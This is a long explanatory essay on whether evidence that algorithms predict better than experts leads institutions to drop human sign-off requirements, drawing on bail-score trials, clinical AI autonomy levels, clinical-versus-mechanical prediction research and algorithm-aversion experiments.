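# Does demonstrated machine superiority reliably erode human sign-off requirements?

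## What is a sign-off requirement, and what would count as losing it?

A sign-off requirement is a rule that a person must approve a decision recommended by a formula or computer program before it takes effect. Courts, hospitals and welfare offices all have such rules, which may rest on a statute, an employer's policy or only settled practice. Whether the requirement survives once the machine turns out to decide better than the person is an empirical question, but the evidence is hard to interpret without first establishing what each person may do with the machine's output.

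At a bail hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge chooses between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets the arrested person go without depositing any money. A scoring system called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses the person's age and criminal history to produce three scores, for the risks of missing court, of new crime and of new violent crime. A fixed formula combines these scores with some local settings to produce a recommendation for either a bond or bail. Only the judge can order one or the other, and the judge may decide against the recommendation.

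An override is a decision to depart from the machine's recommendation, and a veto is the power to make one. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report interim results from a trial of 1,891 Dane County cases that randomized whether the judge saw the PSA's output. When judges saw it, they went against the recommendation in about a quarter of cases. Most of these overrides were lenient. Judges chose a signature bond in 162 cases where the PSA recommended cash bail, and cash bail in 70 cases where it recommended a signature bond. But when judges did not see the recommendation, their decisions still differed from it in about 30% of cases. Seeing the recommendation therefore shifted roughly one decision in eighteen, which can't be worked out from the override count alone.

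### Approving, monitoring and sampling

People use "human oversight" for several arrangements. Under a sign-off requirement, a person must approve each case before anything happens. Under monitoring, outputs take effect automatically while someone watches and can step in. A person may also review a sample afterwards, which can improve the system but comes too late for the decisions in the sample. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, covers all three in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). The checklist has items on overriding single outputs, on authority to halt a whole system, and on auditing a fixed share of the logs, with 10% as an example.

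*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) sets out a five-level scale for medical AI that shows where approval stops. The table uses the paper's levels and names. The prescription renewal is only an illustration.

| Level | Name | A prescription renewal at this level | Who releases the order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The program displays the patient's medication history | The clinician |
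| A1 | Advisory decision support | The program suggests renewing | The clinician |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | The program prepares an order that is ready to send | The clinician, case by case |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | The program sends renewals for a fixed list of drugs | The program |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | The program renews and adjusts treatment over time | The program |

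The sign-off requirement ends between A2 and A3, at what Liu and Liu call the delegation boundary. Above that boundary, a clinic has only monitoring and sampling. These do little good when an action can't be undone, so *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* places human oversight before irreversible steps rather than at a nominal final review.

Liu and Liu apply a level to one task and one action within a particular workflow, never to a product as a whole. The same program might be at A3 for renewals and A1 for new prescriptions, so "the hospital dropped the human check" means little without the class of decisions it refers to. A level also doesn't measure ability. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* points out that a highly capable system can hold little delegated authority if a clinician must still approve each action. The Dane County formula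 would be at A1, and so would a far better formula until the county changed its rules.

In November 2026 Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted draft language for a law on clinical AI. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), the draft says that for a review to be meaningful, a licensed provider must evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches that patient, and must have authority to change or reject it. Checking a sample does not count, and neither does letting the output go ahead unless the clinician stops it. The draft also excludes review by a clinician who is overloaded, rushed or too poorly informed to assess the output, so the definition covers whether the approver has thought about the output as well as who the approver is.

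### Four things that can happen to the requirement

When there is good evidence that a machine decides better, an institution may remove or narrow the sign-off requirement. Removal abolishes the requirement for a whole class of decisions. Narrowing keeps it for some cases, such as uncertain or adverse ones, and drops it for the rest. Jia, Evans and Porter (2025) propose narrowing in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*. Under their proposal, the program would act alone on patient cases that meet set criteria and only assist on the others.

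The rule can also remain in force after the examination behind it has disappeared. In this outcome, called nominal review, a person still signs, but nothing they do could change the result. The remaining outcome is persistence, in which the requirement still covers the whole class of cases and the reviewer still examines them in a way that can change the result.

Nominal review is the reason to track the formal rule and the actual practice separately, because it looks like persistence in the rules alone. From 2014 to 2019, an algorithm in Poland's employment offices sorted job seekers into three groups that determined how much help each received, and client advisers had formal authority to change the result. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes how heavy workloads, little training and a lack of clear guidance on when to override undermined that authority,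 as did some local managers who discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without enough scrutiny, can make a review nominal even where no manager interferes.

Measuring practice is harder than reading a rule. The EDPS suggests override frequency as an indicator, but a low rate could mean either that the machine is nearly always right or that reviewers aren't checking its output. Planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch would distinguish the two, and its checklist includes that exercise. Most institutions publish neither number, so judgments about practice will often rest on less evidence than judgments about rules.

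### What it takes to demonstrate superiority

Demonstrated superiority means evidence, from comparable cases with known outcomes, that the machine alone decides more accurately than the experts it would replace. The machine's accuracy figure alone is not enough. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, asked whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy would be good enough for an algorithm that detects sepsis, and answered that nobody knows. Part of the difficulty is that none of those figures means much without the clinicians' accuracy on the same patients.

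A full comparison has separate results for the machine alone, the human alone and the human with the machine. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, explains why none of these results can be inferred from the others. A score can predict reoffending reasonably well and still do no better than judges. It can also beat judges on its own but improve nothing as advice, because judges disregard it or follow it in the wrong cases. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found something close to this across ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and rearrest prediction. When people's first judgment was wrong and the AI's contrary advice was right, they adopted the advice only 34% of the time. The study also tried a different workflow, in which the human and the AI judge separately and a second person breaks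 ties. Accuracy was about 4.5 percentage points higher than with ordinary advice. The result for the human with the machine therefore depends on how an institution arranges the work.

Known outcomes are the harder condition. Nobody can observe how a person who got cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, since the decision under study selects which outcomes anyone gets to see. The Dane County trial solves part of it by randomising. There are two kinds of error to count: signature bonds for people who go on to misbehave, and cash bail for people who would have behaved. Needless cash bail is invisible case by case, but its total equals everyone who would have behaved on a bond minus those who got a bond and did behave. Hence

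errors = (bond, misbehaved) + (all who would have behaved) − (bond, behaved).

Because cases were randomly assigned to come with or without a recommendation, the middle term is the same in both groups apart from random variation. Subtracting one group's error rate from the other's cancels that term and leaves only quantities in the court records. The term does not cancel when the formula is evaluated on its own. If the formula favored a bond but the judge set cash bail, the records don't show what would have happened under a bond, so the researchers can calculate only a range within which the difference must lie.

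Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing the judge the formula's recommendation did not significantly change the error rate, and that the formula alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly by imposing cash bail on people who would have behaved. The ranking depends partly on how one weighs the errors, so their method lets the weight vary. Someone who considers a missed violent crime many times worse than needless bail will judge a harsh formula more favorably. The data are interim, and the researchers present them as an illustration of the method. But if the findings hold up, the formula has not been shown to outperform the judge in Dane County, so the judge's continuing veto does not show an institution resisting a better machine.

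### Why a win in one place may not travel

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi use a notation that helps show why laboratory results may not transfer to courtrooms. The machine's forecast is f(X), where X stands for recorded facts such as age and prior arrests. The judge's forecast is g(X, U, ε), where U is whatever the judge learns about the case that is not in the data, and ε is noise, such as fatigue or a defendant's demeanour. Many laboratory studies give people a short written summary containing only X. This removes both the judge's extra knowledge and the distractions, so human forecasts could be more or less accurate in a real courtroom. Participants in some experiments are also told after each case whether they were right. Judges do not get this feedback, and it probably makes human forecasts look better than they would in court.

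A tool's accuracy can also differ between populations. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of nine sentencing instruments that measured how well each ranks people by risk, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Even among studies of more than 500 people, the results ranged from 0.57 to 0.75. Some of that spread comes from the instruments and some from the places, and there is too little research to tell how a given instrument would do somewhere new. In medicine, the EDPS notes that IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, gave unsafe or incorrect recommendations in a number of cases in real use. It had particular trouble with rare cancers and atypical patients, on which it had too little training. A hospital that asks for local results before it gives up its veto may therefore be judging the evidence correctly, though it may also be stalling.

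### Two rival expectations

One view is that institutions will drop human review once machines do better. A reviewer costs money and time, and if the reviewer's overrides are wrong more often than right, they also make the results worse. An institution that drops the review will then be cheaper and more accurate than its competitors, and they will follow. Much of the support for this view comes from decades of studies comparing formulas with experts. Some reformers want to write it into law. The Cicero Institute, a policy group, has drafted a model bill that would grant a company's clinical AI a full licence once its performance matches or exceeds that of "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider", according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026). Idaho and Iowa legislators introduced earlier versions, which did not pass. Even the American Medical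 Association, the main US doctors' organisation, now holds that AI must earn clinical authority through evidence, as Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA*, though this leaves open how much evidence is enough.

The opposing view is that professions, law and the public will keep the check whatever the accuracy figures show. Berger and colleagues give the usual reason, which is that a human expert, unlike an algorithm, can be held legally and ethically accountable. An earlier paper on the Dane County trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also lists agency and accountability among the reasons people still make consequential decisions in areas where research has exposed their weaknesses. In Utah, where the company Doctronic is testing AI for prescription renewals, a practitioner still authorised every request as of November 2026, and the state's medical licensing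 board had urged suspension in April. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects that renewals often need individual judgment about side effects, overdue laboratory work or a changed condition. That objection is about accuracy, so a good enough trial could answer it. But if the requirement stays in place because people want someone to hold responsible, which no trial could provide, better machines will not remove it.

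### What "reliably" would demand

To show that superiority reliably erodes sign-off, the requirement would have to be removed in most of the cases where someone has demonstrated superiority. A few striking removals would not be enough, and cases without such a demonstration count neither for nor against the claim. Widespread narrowing would support the weaker claim that evidence of superiority shrinks the requirement without ending it.

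For a removal to count, evidence of the machine's superiority must also have caused it. Timing is one test, since an institution that dropped the check before measuring accuracy was responding to something else. Under the Cicero bill, a company would get a provisional licence on its sworn word if the state missed a 90-day deadline, and a removal that came about that way would owe more to the missed deadline than to any trial. A shortage of clinicians could also explain a removal. Utah's pilot responds to the difficulty of seeing a clinician just to renew a medicine, and a state with too few prescribers might accept a program that is merely adequate.

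Review can also become nominal, with staff signing off on decisions they haven't properly checked. This can happen under a bad system as easily as under a good one, so it supports the claim only where reviewers stopped checking because the machine had proved better than they were. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, matched tax records against welfare claims and issued debt notices that staff were formally supposed to validate. Many staff passed them without proper review because managers set targets for volume. The EDPS describes the result as widespread injustice, so the machine's accuracy cannot explain the lack of review.

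## How strong is the evidence that formulas beat experts, and what did the professions do with it?

Psychologists use the term mechanical prediction for any method that combines information by a fixed rule, such as an equation, a table or a tally of points. Clinical judgment is their term for combining information in an expert's head, whether the expert is a doctor, a parole board member or an admissions dean. Researchers have compared the two since the 1920s, and their results are the main reason to expect that human review will be dropped once a fair comparison shows that a machine does better.

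### The early comparisons

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 people paroled from three Illinois prisons. He took 21 facts from each file, such as the type of crime, sentence, age and previous offenses, and counted how many favored success on parole, giving each the same weight. Prison psychiatrists also made predictions, and *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a set of long extracts from a book by the psychologist Paul Meehl, gives the results for two of them. Their predictions of success were right 85% and 80% of the time, compared with 76% for the tally. Their predictions of failure were right 30% and 51% of the time, compared with 69% for the tally. The psychiatrists probably looked more accurate than they were because they could skip cases they found doubtful, while the tally had to cover everyone.

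However, all 3,000 had already been paroled, so the records could not show how well the tally would have worked for prisoners the board did not release. The same selective labels problem limits the Dane County trial.

The psychologist Theodore Sarbin (1943) gave the experts a larger information advantage. The study followed 162 students who entered the University of Minnesota's arts college in the fall of 1939. A clerk put two numbers, high school rank and a college aptitude score, into an equation based on an earlier group of students. Five counselors had both numbers plus other test scores, a personality inventory, an eight-page form and an interviewer's notes, and they also met each student. Sarbin measured the correlation between predicted and actual grades, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For the 89 women, the correlation was .70 for the equation and .69 for the counselors.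 For the 73 men, it was .45 for the equation and .35 for the counselors.

Later writers have treated the men's result as stronger evidence than it is. Meehl's book reports no significant difference between the two methods. But *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) calls the men's gap significant, and Highhouse's *Stubborn Reliance on Intuition and Subjectivity in Employee Selection* gives only the men's figures. The safer reading is that a thick file and an interview did not improve the counselors' predictions.

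The widest gap between formula and experts came from a psychiatric hospital. Wittman (1941) built a 30-item scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy, and set the weights by judgment from earlier research. Many items were themselves psychiatrists' impressions. Grove and Meehl reproduce the results for 343 patients in five outcome groups. Of the 56 patients who went into remission, the scale classified 90% correctly and the psychiatric staff 52%. Of the 139 who did not improve, the scale classified 85% correctly and the staff 49%. Across all five groups, this works out to about 81% for the scale and 45% for the staff. The outcomes were also rated at a staff meeting, which if anything should have raised the staff's score.

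Meehl collected such studies in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) and counted 16 to 20, depending on how strict the criteria were. In all but one, the formula roughly matched or beat the clinicians, and Grove and Meehl later rescored the exception as a tie because its statistics were inflated. Meehl was cautious about the tally at the time. Nearly all the studies predicted success in training, reoffending or recovery from psychosis. Some tested an equation on the same people used to set its weights, which makes an equation look better than it is. Little was known about how skilled the clinicians were.

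One study in the book comes close to a sign-off arrangement. Melton had 14 counselors forecast the grades of 543 freshmen after interviews of 45 minutes to an hour. Eleven counselors were less accurate than a two-variable equation, and three were more accurate by margins that could be due to chance. Counselors who knew the equation's forecast before making their own tended to be less accurate than that forecast, though this result was only borderline significant. Access to the equation helped the weakest counselors catch up with the best.

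### How big is the advantage?

Grove and Meehl pooled 136 studies containing 617 comparisons. The predictions ranged from medical diagnoses and parole violations to business failures and football results. In every study, both methods had to predict the same people, and the formula could not have information that the expert lacked. In most of them, the expert had more information. Grove and Meehl converted the median difference in each study to a common unit and treated anything smaller than 0.1 as a tie. The formula did better in 64 studies, the expert did better in 8, and 64 were ties. The eight had no obvious feature in common that would mark out a kind of work in which experts do better.

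A difference of 0.1 is roughly the gap between being right 50% of the time and being right 60% of the time. Over 1,000 yes-or-no cases, the expert would make 500 mistakes and the formula 400. When accuracy is already high, a smaller gap meets the threshold, about 90% against 95%. Since half of the studies fell short of this threshold, it is more accurate to say that the formula rarely loses than that it usually wins. Grove and Meehl argue that ties should count in the formula's favor because it is usually cheaper, which is a fair argument about cost but doesn't show that the formula predicts better.

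*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) is the full analysis of this collection, so it is not separate evidence. The average advantage of mechanical prediction was about 10%. Depending on the analysis, the formula was substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies and the clinicians in 6% to 16%. The pattern held regardless of the clinicians' experience, and clinicians did relatively worse when the information included a clinical interview. A separate meta-analysis by Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) also found an advantage for statistical methods. According to Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, 52% of its 48 predictions favored statistical methods, 38% showed comparable performance and 10% favored clinical judgment.

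*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, a 2013 meta-analysis by Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, pooled 25 samples from 17 studies of hiring and admissions. The table gives the average correlations and converts each into the number of people, out of every 100 accepted, who would turn out to be in the better half of performers. Random selection would give 50. The conversion assumes bell-shaped scores and an institution that accepts the half of its applicants with the best predictions.

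| Outcome | Formula, correlation | Experts, correlation | Formula, good choices per 100 | Experts, good choices per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | .44 | .28 | 65 | 59 |
| Job advancement | .42 | .36 | 64 | 62 |
| Performance in training | .31 | .16 | 60 | 55 |
| College or graduate grades | .58 | .48 | 70 | 66 |
| Other academic achievement | .47 | .46 | 66 | 65 |

Kuncel and colleagues describe the first row as an improvement of more than 50%. That figure refers to the correlation, and under the table's assumptions it amounts to about six more good hires in every hundred. For an employer who takes three applicants in ten, they calculate that combining the scores by judgment loses about a quarter of what the selection system contributes. The formula had the higher raw correlation in 24 of the 25 samples. The exception was a group of 38 students, where the correlation was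 .74 for faculty ratings and .54 for the formula. The strictest correction for fitting an equation to a small sample removes the formula's advantage on two of the five outcomes but doesn't reverse it. The data did not allow a correction for measurement error, so the true gaps could be larger.

A company that hires thousands of people should care a great deal about six extra good hires in every hundred. A manager who hires four people a year would gain about one extra good hire every four years, and could not tell that gain from luck.

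### Why a simple rule wins

Kuncel and colleagues explain the gap with the lens model, a framework from the psychologist Egon Brunswik. It describes an expert as someone who applies a private equation to the facts, with some wobble from case to case. Four quantities then determine the expert's accuracy. Re is how well the best equation predicts the outcome. G is how closely the expert's private equation agrees with the best one. Rs is how consistently the expert applies the private equation, and C is any valid insight that neither equation captures. The standard formula is

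accuracy = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²).

Suppose that Re is 0.6, G is 0.9 and Rs is 0.8. In studies, C is typically zero or very close to it, so the second term drops out. The expert's accuracy is then 0.43, against 0.60 for the best equation. An equation that copied the expert's own weights and applied them identically every time would score 0.54, which is still higher than the expert's score.

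In 1970, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who had judged from personality test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted an equation to each clinician's ratings without using the correct diagnoses. Each equation predicted the diagnoses better than the clinician whose ratings it was fitted to. The improvement was small, but Grove and Meehl count 15 studies that replicated it. Since the equations contained only the clinicians' own habits of judgment, the difference has to come from clinicians applying those habits inconsistently.

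The choice of weights matters less than one might expect. Burgess weighted every factor equally, and Grove and Meehl cite research in which even randomly scrambled weights did remarkably well. In their own collection of studies, though, properly fitted equations did best.

Experts seem to be much better at observing facts than at combining them. In one study from Meehl's book, skilled readers of case files rated fairly complex features of each case. A crude formula that combined their ratings predicted clients' progress with a correlation of .52 on new cases. When the same readers predicted progress directly, their predictions had no validity, and they disagreed with one another. Sign-off requirements often have the program gather and combine the recorded facts and the person make the overall judgment, even though that is the step experts have done worst at.

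Recht argues that the formula's success follows almost by definition from how researchers score predictions. If they judge predictions by average success, the best method is to group people with the same recorded facts and predict each group's most common outcome. If 70 of 100 parolees with identical files will stay out of trouble, predicting success for all of them gives 70 correct answers. An expert who picks 30 to fail on a hunch will be right about 58 times. To beat 70, the expert must use information outside the file to find a subgroup whose members are more likely to fail than to succeed.

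The argument for formulas holds only when there are few possible outcomes, a machine can read the data, and the future resembles the past. Meehl accepted the first two limits and thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions. Proving that a formula beats experts who have the same data also doesn't rule out that an expert with extra information could beat the formula.

### The broken leg

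Meehl supplied the standard example of such extra knowledge. An equation gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the movies on Friday night, but a researcher then learns that the professor broke a leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. Nobody would keep the 84% estimate. Broken-leg cases, in which the expert knows a rare, decisive fact that the formula does not contain, are probably the best argument for giving a person a veto.

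Grove and Meehl accept the example but deny that it helps experts in practice. When the expert and the formula agree, they are right or wrong together, so any difference in accuracy comes from the cases where they disagree. An expert who was usually right in those cases would also be more accurate overall, which is not what the studies show. If the formula is right in 600 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, the expert is right in 500, and they disagree on 300, then the formula is right in 200 of the disagreements and the expert in 100. By overriding the formula, the expert introduces two mistakes for every one corrected. In a study where the two tie, the corrections and new mistakes roughly cancel out.

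Experts make too many exceptions to formulas. A hip cast is an unusually good reason to overrule a prediction because anyone can verify it and everyone knows how it affects a person's plans. A parole officer's impression that a prisoner has reformed is harder to verify, and its effect on the prisoner's behavior is less clear. People also remember the formula's errors that they caught and forget the correct predictions that they overrode.

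The arithmetic applies to departures from the formula as a group, though, and Grove and Meehl concede that some kinds may still be worthwhile. In many disagreements, the expert probably has no special fact and has simply weighed the ordinary facts differently or less consistently. A large number of these could hide a smaller number of sound corrections. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two, and they recommended that experts set a high threshold for overruling the equation.

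Highhouse cites one indirect estimate, which Robyn Dawes made in 1971 from the decisions of a four-person graduate admissions committee. An equation that imitated the committee had a correlation of .25 with the outcome. The part of the committee's decisions that the equation didn't capture, including any broken legs, had a correlation of .01. One committee isn't enough to be conclusive, but the result suggests that a veto should be limited to facts that someone else can check and whose effect is well known, which is much narrower than the veto most sign-off requirements grant.

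### Where the evidence is thin

Much of this research is old, and some of the outcomes it uses are opinions. The hiring studies usually measure job performance by a supervisor's rating, and Wittman's outcomes came from a staff meeting. A formula that predicts such judgments well may not predict what an institution wants to know.

Few of the comparisons tested a formula in a new place. Clinicians may doubt that a published formula will work locally. Grove and Meehl reply that a formula 20% more accurate than clinicians elsewhere could lose 10% in the move and still be ahead. But the average lead in their collection is only about 10%, so a loss of that size would eliminate it. Their better suggestion is to have a trainee or a clerk tally the formula's hits and misses for a few hundred local cases, which would show the clinic whether the formula is superior there.

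Better prediction also doesn't always lead to better decisions. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) criticizes clinical researchers for treating prediction as an end in itself instead of as a step toward choosing a treatment. Suppose a doctor should give a drug whenever the chance of illness exceeds 30%. A formula that corrects an estimate from 60% to 80% improves the prediction but doesn't change the treatment. Only corrections that cross the 30% threshold matter to the patient, and a hit rate doesn't measure how often those occur.

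None of these limits rescues the claim that experts generally predict better, for which there is almost no evidence.

### What the professions did

Meehl's book alarmed clinicians and prompted many new comparisons, often by researchers who hoped the clinicians would win. The scientific argument eventually died down. Robert Holt, who had criticized Meehl's position for decades, wrote in 1986 that clinicians who still believed they could predict anything better than a suitably programmed computer were foolish and at times unethical. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), an appraisal of Meehl's work, describes his conclusion as one that "has stood up extremely well".

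Practice changed much less. *Survey on the Use of Clinical and Mechanical Prediction Methods* (2009) reports answers from 183 of the 491 American clinical psychologists contacted. Of those who replied, 98% used clinical judgment to make predictions and 31% used mechanical methods, so at least 29% used both. Even the psychologists who used formulas had rarely given up judgment. The most common reason respondents gave for not using a formula was that they thought the idea was conceptually misguided. The 37% response rate makes the exact figures uncertain, but *Connecting clinical and actuarial prediction with rule-based methods* (Fokkema, Smits and colleagues, 2015) still described actuarial methods as not widely used in clinical practice.

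Even after sixty years of evidence, most of these psychologists had no formula's recommendations to sign off on, so they were not deciding whether to keep doing so. Insurance is an exception. According to Grove and Meehl, an insurer's examining physician makes a recommendation, but if it conflicts with a strong actuarial finding, the insurer follows the actuarial finding.

Employers resembled the psychologists. Highhouse (2008) describes a survey in which 201 human resources executives rated the traditional unstructured interview above every kind of written test, although the tests usually predict performance better. Ignorance does not fully explain this, because in another survey 206 human resources professionals agreed by more than three to one that tests are an effective way to evaluate candidates, and by a similar margin that an informal conversation reveals more. In an experiment by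 Lievens and colleagues, retail managers gave more weight to extraversion than intelligence when an interview had measured extraversion, and the reverse when it had measured intelligence.

Highhouse traces the preference for intuition to the beliefs that near-perfect prediction is possible and that people become good at judging candidates through experience. The first belief makes a test that leaves most of the variation in performance unexplained look defective, even when every alternative leaves more. *Why don't they learn*, a reply to Highhouse, suggests how these beliefs survive. Managers get late and partial feedback on the people they hire and often none on the people they reject. They don't recognize this selective labels problem, and they probably assume that the rejections were correct.

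Public institutions sometimes turned the same preference into a rule. Highhouse quotes a US commission on testing, which declared in 1990 that test scores "should not be used alone to make important decisions about individuals". In *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003), a Supreme Court case about race in admissions at the University of Michigan, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor objected that the university's system was "a nonindividualized, mechanical one". She was objecting to how the university treated applicants, and a more accurate formula would not have resolved that.

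### The objections, and the reasons behind them

Grove and Meehl list 17 objections that practitioners raise against mechanical prediction. One of the most popular is that a sensible professional uses both the formula and their own judgment, so there is no need to choose. They reply that the two methods often disagree about the same person, and an admissions committee can't both admit and reject an applicant. A sign-off requirement settles every such conflict in favor of the professional's judgment, even though the evidence generally favors the formula in those cases.

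Another objection is that statistics describe groups, but a professional deals with a unique individual. Grove and Meehl imagine a prisoner whom a dictator forces to play Russian roulette once, with a choice between a six-chamber revolver holding one live round and another holding five. Nobody would call the odds irrelevant to that choice. They do take seriously the problem of which group to use for a given person, since the same patient can have different probabilities of an outcome as a man of 75, as a heart patient and as someone who walks five miles a day.

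Some clinicians say that the results don't apply to them. Grove and Meehl answer that if only one or two clinicians in a hundred beat the formula, anyone who claims to be among them should produce a track record. Others say that clinicians would improve with feedback. But in an earlier study by Goldberg, judges were told immediately whether they were right on each of 861 trials, and they were still far less accurate than an equation with four equally weighted variables. Another objection is that formulas are cold. Grove and Meehl reply that a doctor can choose the drug that works best on average and still be kind to the patient. They consider it worse to give someone a less accurate decision because it feels warmer to the person making it. Clinical judgment can't be defended on cost either, since Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as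 much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula.

Having answered the objections, Grove and Meehl offer six explanations for why people go on resisting:

- Professionals fear for their jobs. If 20 social workers write reports for judges and two could do it as well with a formula, 18 have reason to worry.
- Their self-image depends on the skill in question.
- They are attached to theories that turn out to add nothing to the predictions.
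- They believe that formulas dehumanize clients.
- They dislike the idea of a computer outdoing a human mind.
- Their training never taught them to demand this kind of evidence, which Grove and Meehl think is probably the biggest factor.

These explanations are informed guesses by two committed advocates, who offer no data to separate one from another. The 2009 survey gives the last explanation some support, because differences in how much graduate school had covered mechanical prediction accounted for most of the other patterns in who used it. But no respondent characteristic predicted use well enough to hold up in a statistical cross-check. Experiments on why people reject algorithms came later.

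In their list, Grove and Meehl also treat nearly all resistance as a mistake. Some clinicians said that no formula existed for their work, which Grove and Meehl accept as a valid answer where it is true. Others may have faced a formula whose advantage was too small to notice. Grove and Meehl do not mention legal accountability in any of the 17 objections or six explanations.

### From equations to language models

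Recent comparisons mostly test large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, against doctors. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024) compared a model with hundreds of physicians in five experiments on diagnosis and treatment decisions. It then compared second opinions from the model and from physicians on randomly selected patients in a Boston emergency room, at triage, at the first examination and at admission. The model did better throughout. Using real, randomly selected patients makes this a stronger test than written cases alone. The paper called for prospective trials next, because a better second opinion does not yet show that patients would do better.

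Pooled results look less favorable to the models, but they cover earlier systems and are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison* covers 83 studies published up to June 2024. It found that the models' average diagnostic accuracy was 52.1%, not significantly different from that of physicians overall but significantly worse than that of expert physicians. *In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries* gives the gap with the experts as 15.8 percentage points. The quality of the tests is a more lasting concern. *Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models* reviewed 30 studies with 4,762 cases and rated most of the studies at high risk of bias, mainly because they used cases with known diagnoses. Some of those cases may have been in the models' training data.

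Language models may also lack the consistency that was the main strength of the older formulas. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (2026) compared models with human experts on disability assessments. Both rated how well a person functioned and decided whether to grant a certification that brings benefits. The ratings and decisions were not significantly related in either group. An equation would have linked the two by construction. Where a language model is as inconsistent as the experts, decades of results for equations are not evidence that it will outperform experts, so it has to be tested separately.

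Burgess's tally used 21 facts and could not take account of any others. As Recht points out, language models can process detailed electronic health records, so they can take account of a broken leg if someone has written it down. The expert's special claim to a veto then rests on facts that nobody has recorded.

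## Why do people reject an algorithm they know to be better?

Grove and Meehl could only guess why professionals resist formulas. Experimenters have since tested some of those guesses by paying people for accurate forecasts and having them choose between a human forecaster and an algorithm. Much of this work concerns algorithm aversion, the preference for a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm, whether or not people know the algorithm is more accurate.

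### Watching an algorithm make mistakes

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies in *Algorithm Aversion*. In the first, 361 people at a university laboratory acted as business school admissions officers. They read eight facts about each of several real past applicants, such as test scores and essay quality, and estimated the applicant's later percentile rank among classmates. A statistical model made the same estimates from the same facts. Before the paid round, one group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the right answers, another saw the model's forecasts and the answers, a third did both, and a fourth had no practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more applicants, at a dollar for each estimate within five points of the truth.

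People who had seen the model's results were much less likely to bet on it than people who had not. This cost them money, since the model's forecasts would have earned $1.78 on average and their own $1.38. The pattern recurred in two online studies, with 410 and 1,036 people, where the task was to rank US states by airline passengers and people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Across the five studies, people who saw both sets of forecasts were among the least likely to choose the model, though 83% of them had seen it do better. In three of the four studies with a comparison group, even people who had seen the model do better used it significantly less than that group did.

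In another study, 354 people chose between the model and an earlier participant's forecasts, and those who had seen the model's results were still less likely to choose it, so pride in one's own judgment can't fully explain why people reject the model. Dietvorst and colleagues think people forgive human errors more readily. In the first study, average confidence in the model was about 3.1 out of 5 among people who hadn't seen its results and about 2.6 among those who had. Seeing the results of their own forecasts did not significantly lower people's confidence in those forecasts. People also expected far too much of the model. In the larger airline study, those with no practice expected it to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it placed six correctly.

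It is less clear that these people knew the algorithm was better. Those in the first study who had seen both the model's record and their own reported almost equal confidence in the model and in themselves. The admissions model was also rather weak. If true ranks are spread evenly, someone who answered 50 for every applicant would miss by about 25 points on average. The model missed by about 22, and the participants by about 27. Participants were reasonable to lose faith in such a model, but they should have lost more faith in themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that a large enough advantage would presumably win people over, but they did not find out how large.

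### A small veto as the price of adoption

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people would use a model more if they had some control over its estimates. In a laboratory study, 288 people estimated how 20 high school students had ranked on a math test, for a bonus of up to $5. Everyone learned that a model's estimates missed by 17.5 points on average. When people had to accept the model's estimates unchanged or do without them, 32% used the model. When they could move each estimate by up to 10 points, 76% used it. When they could overrule 10 of the 20 estimates, 73% used it.

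The researchers then shrank the allowance in an online study of 816 people. The model was used by 47% of people who couldn't change its estimates, 71% of those who could move them by up to 10 or 5 points, and 68% of those who could move them by up to 2 points. People with the two-point allowance moved the estimates by 1.33 points on average. Participants seem to have wanted some say in the result, without caring much how large it was.

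That wish extends to forecasts made by people. In a further experiment, a five-point allowance raised the share of people willing to use an algorithm's forecasts from 46% to 69%, and the share willing to use another person's from 21% to 41%.

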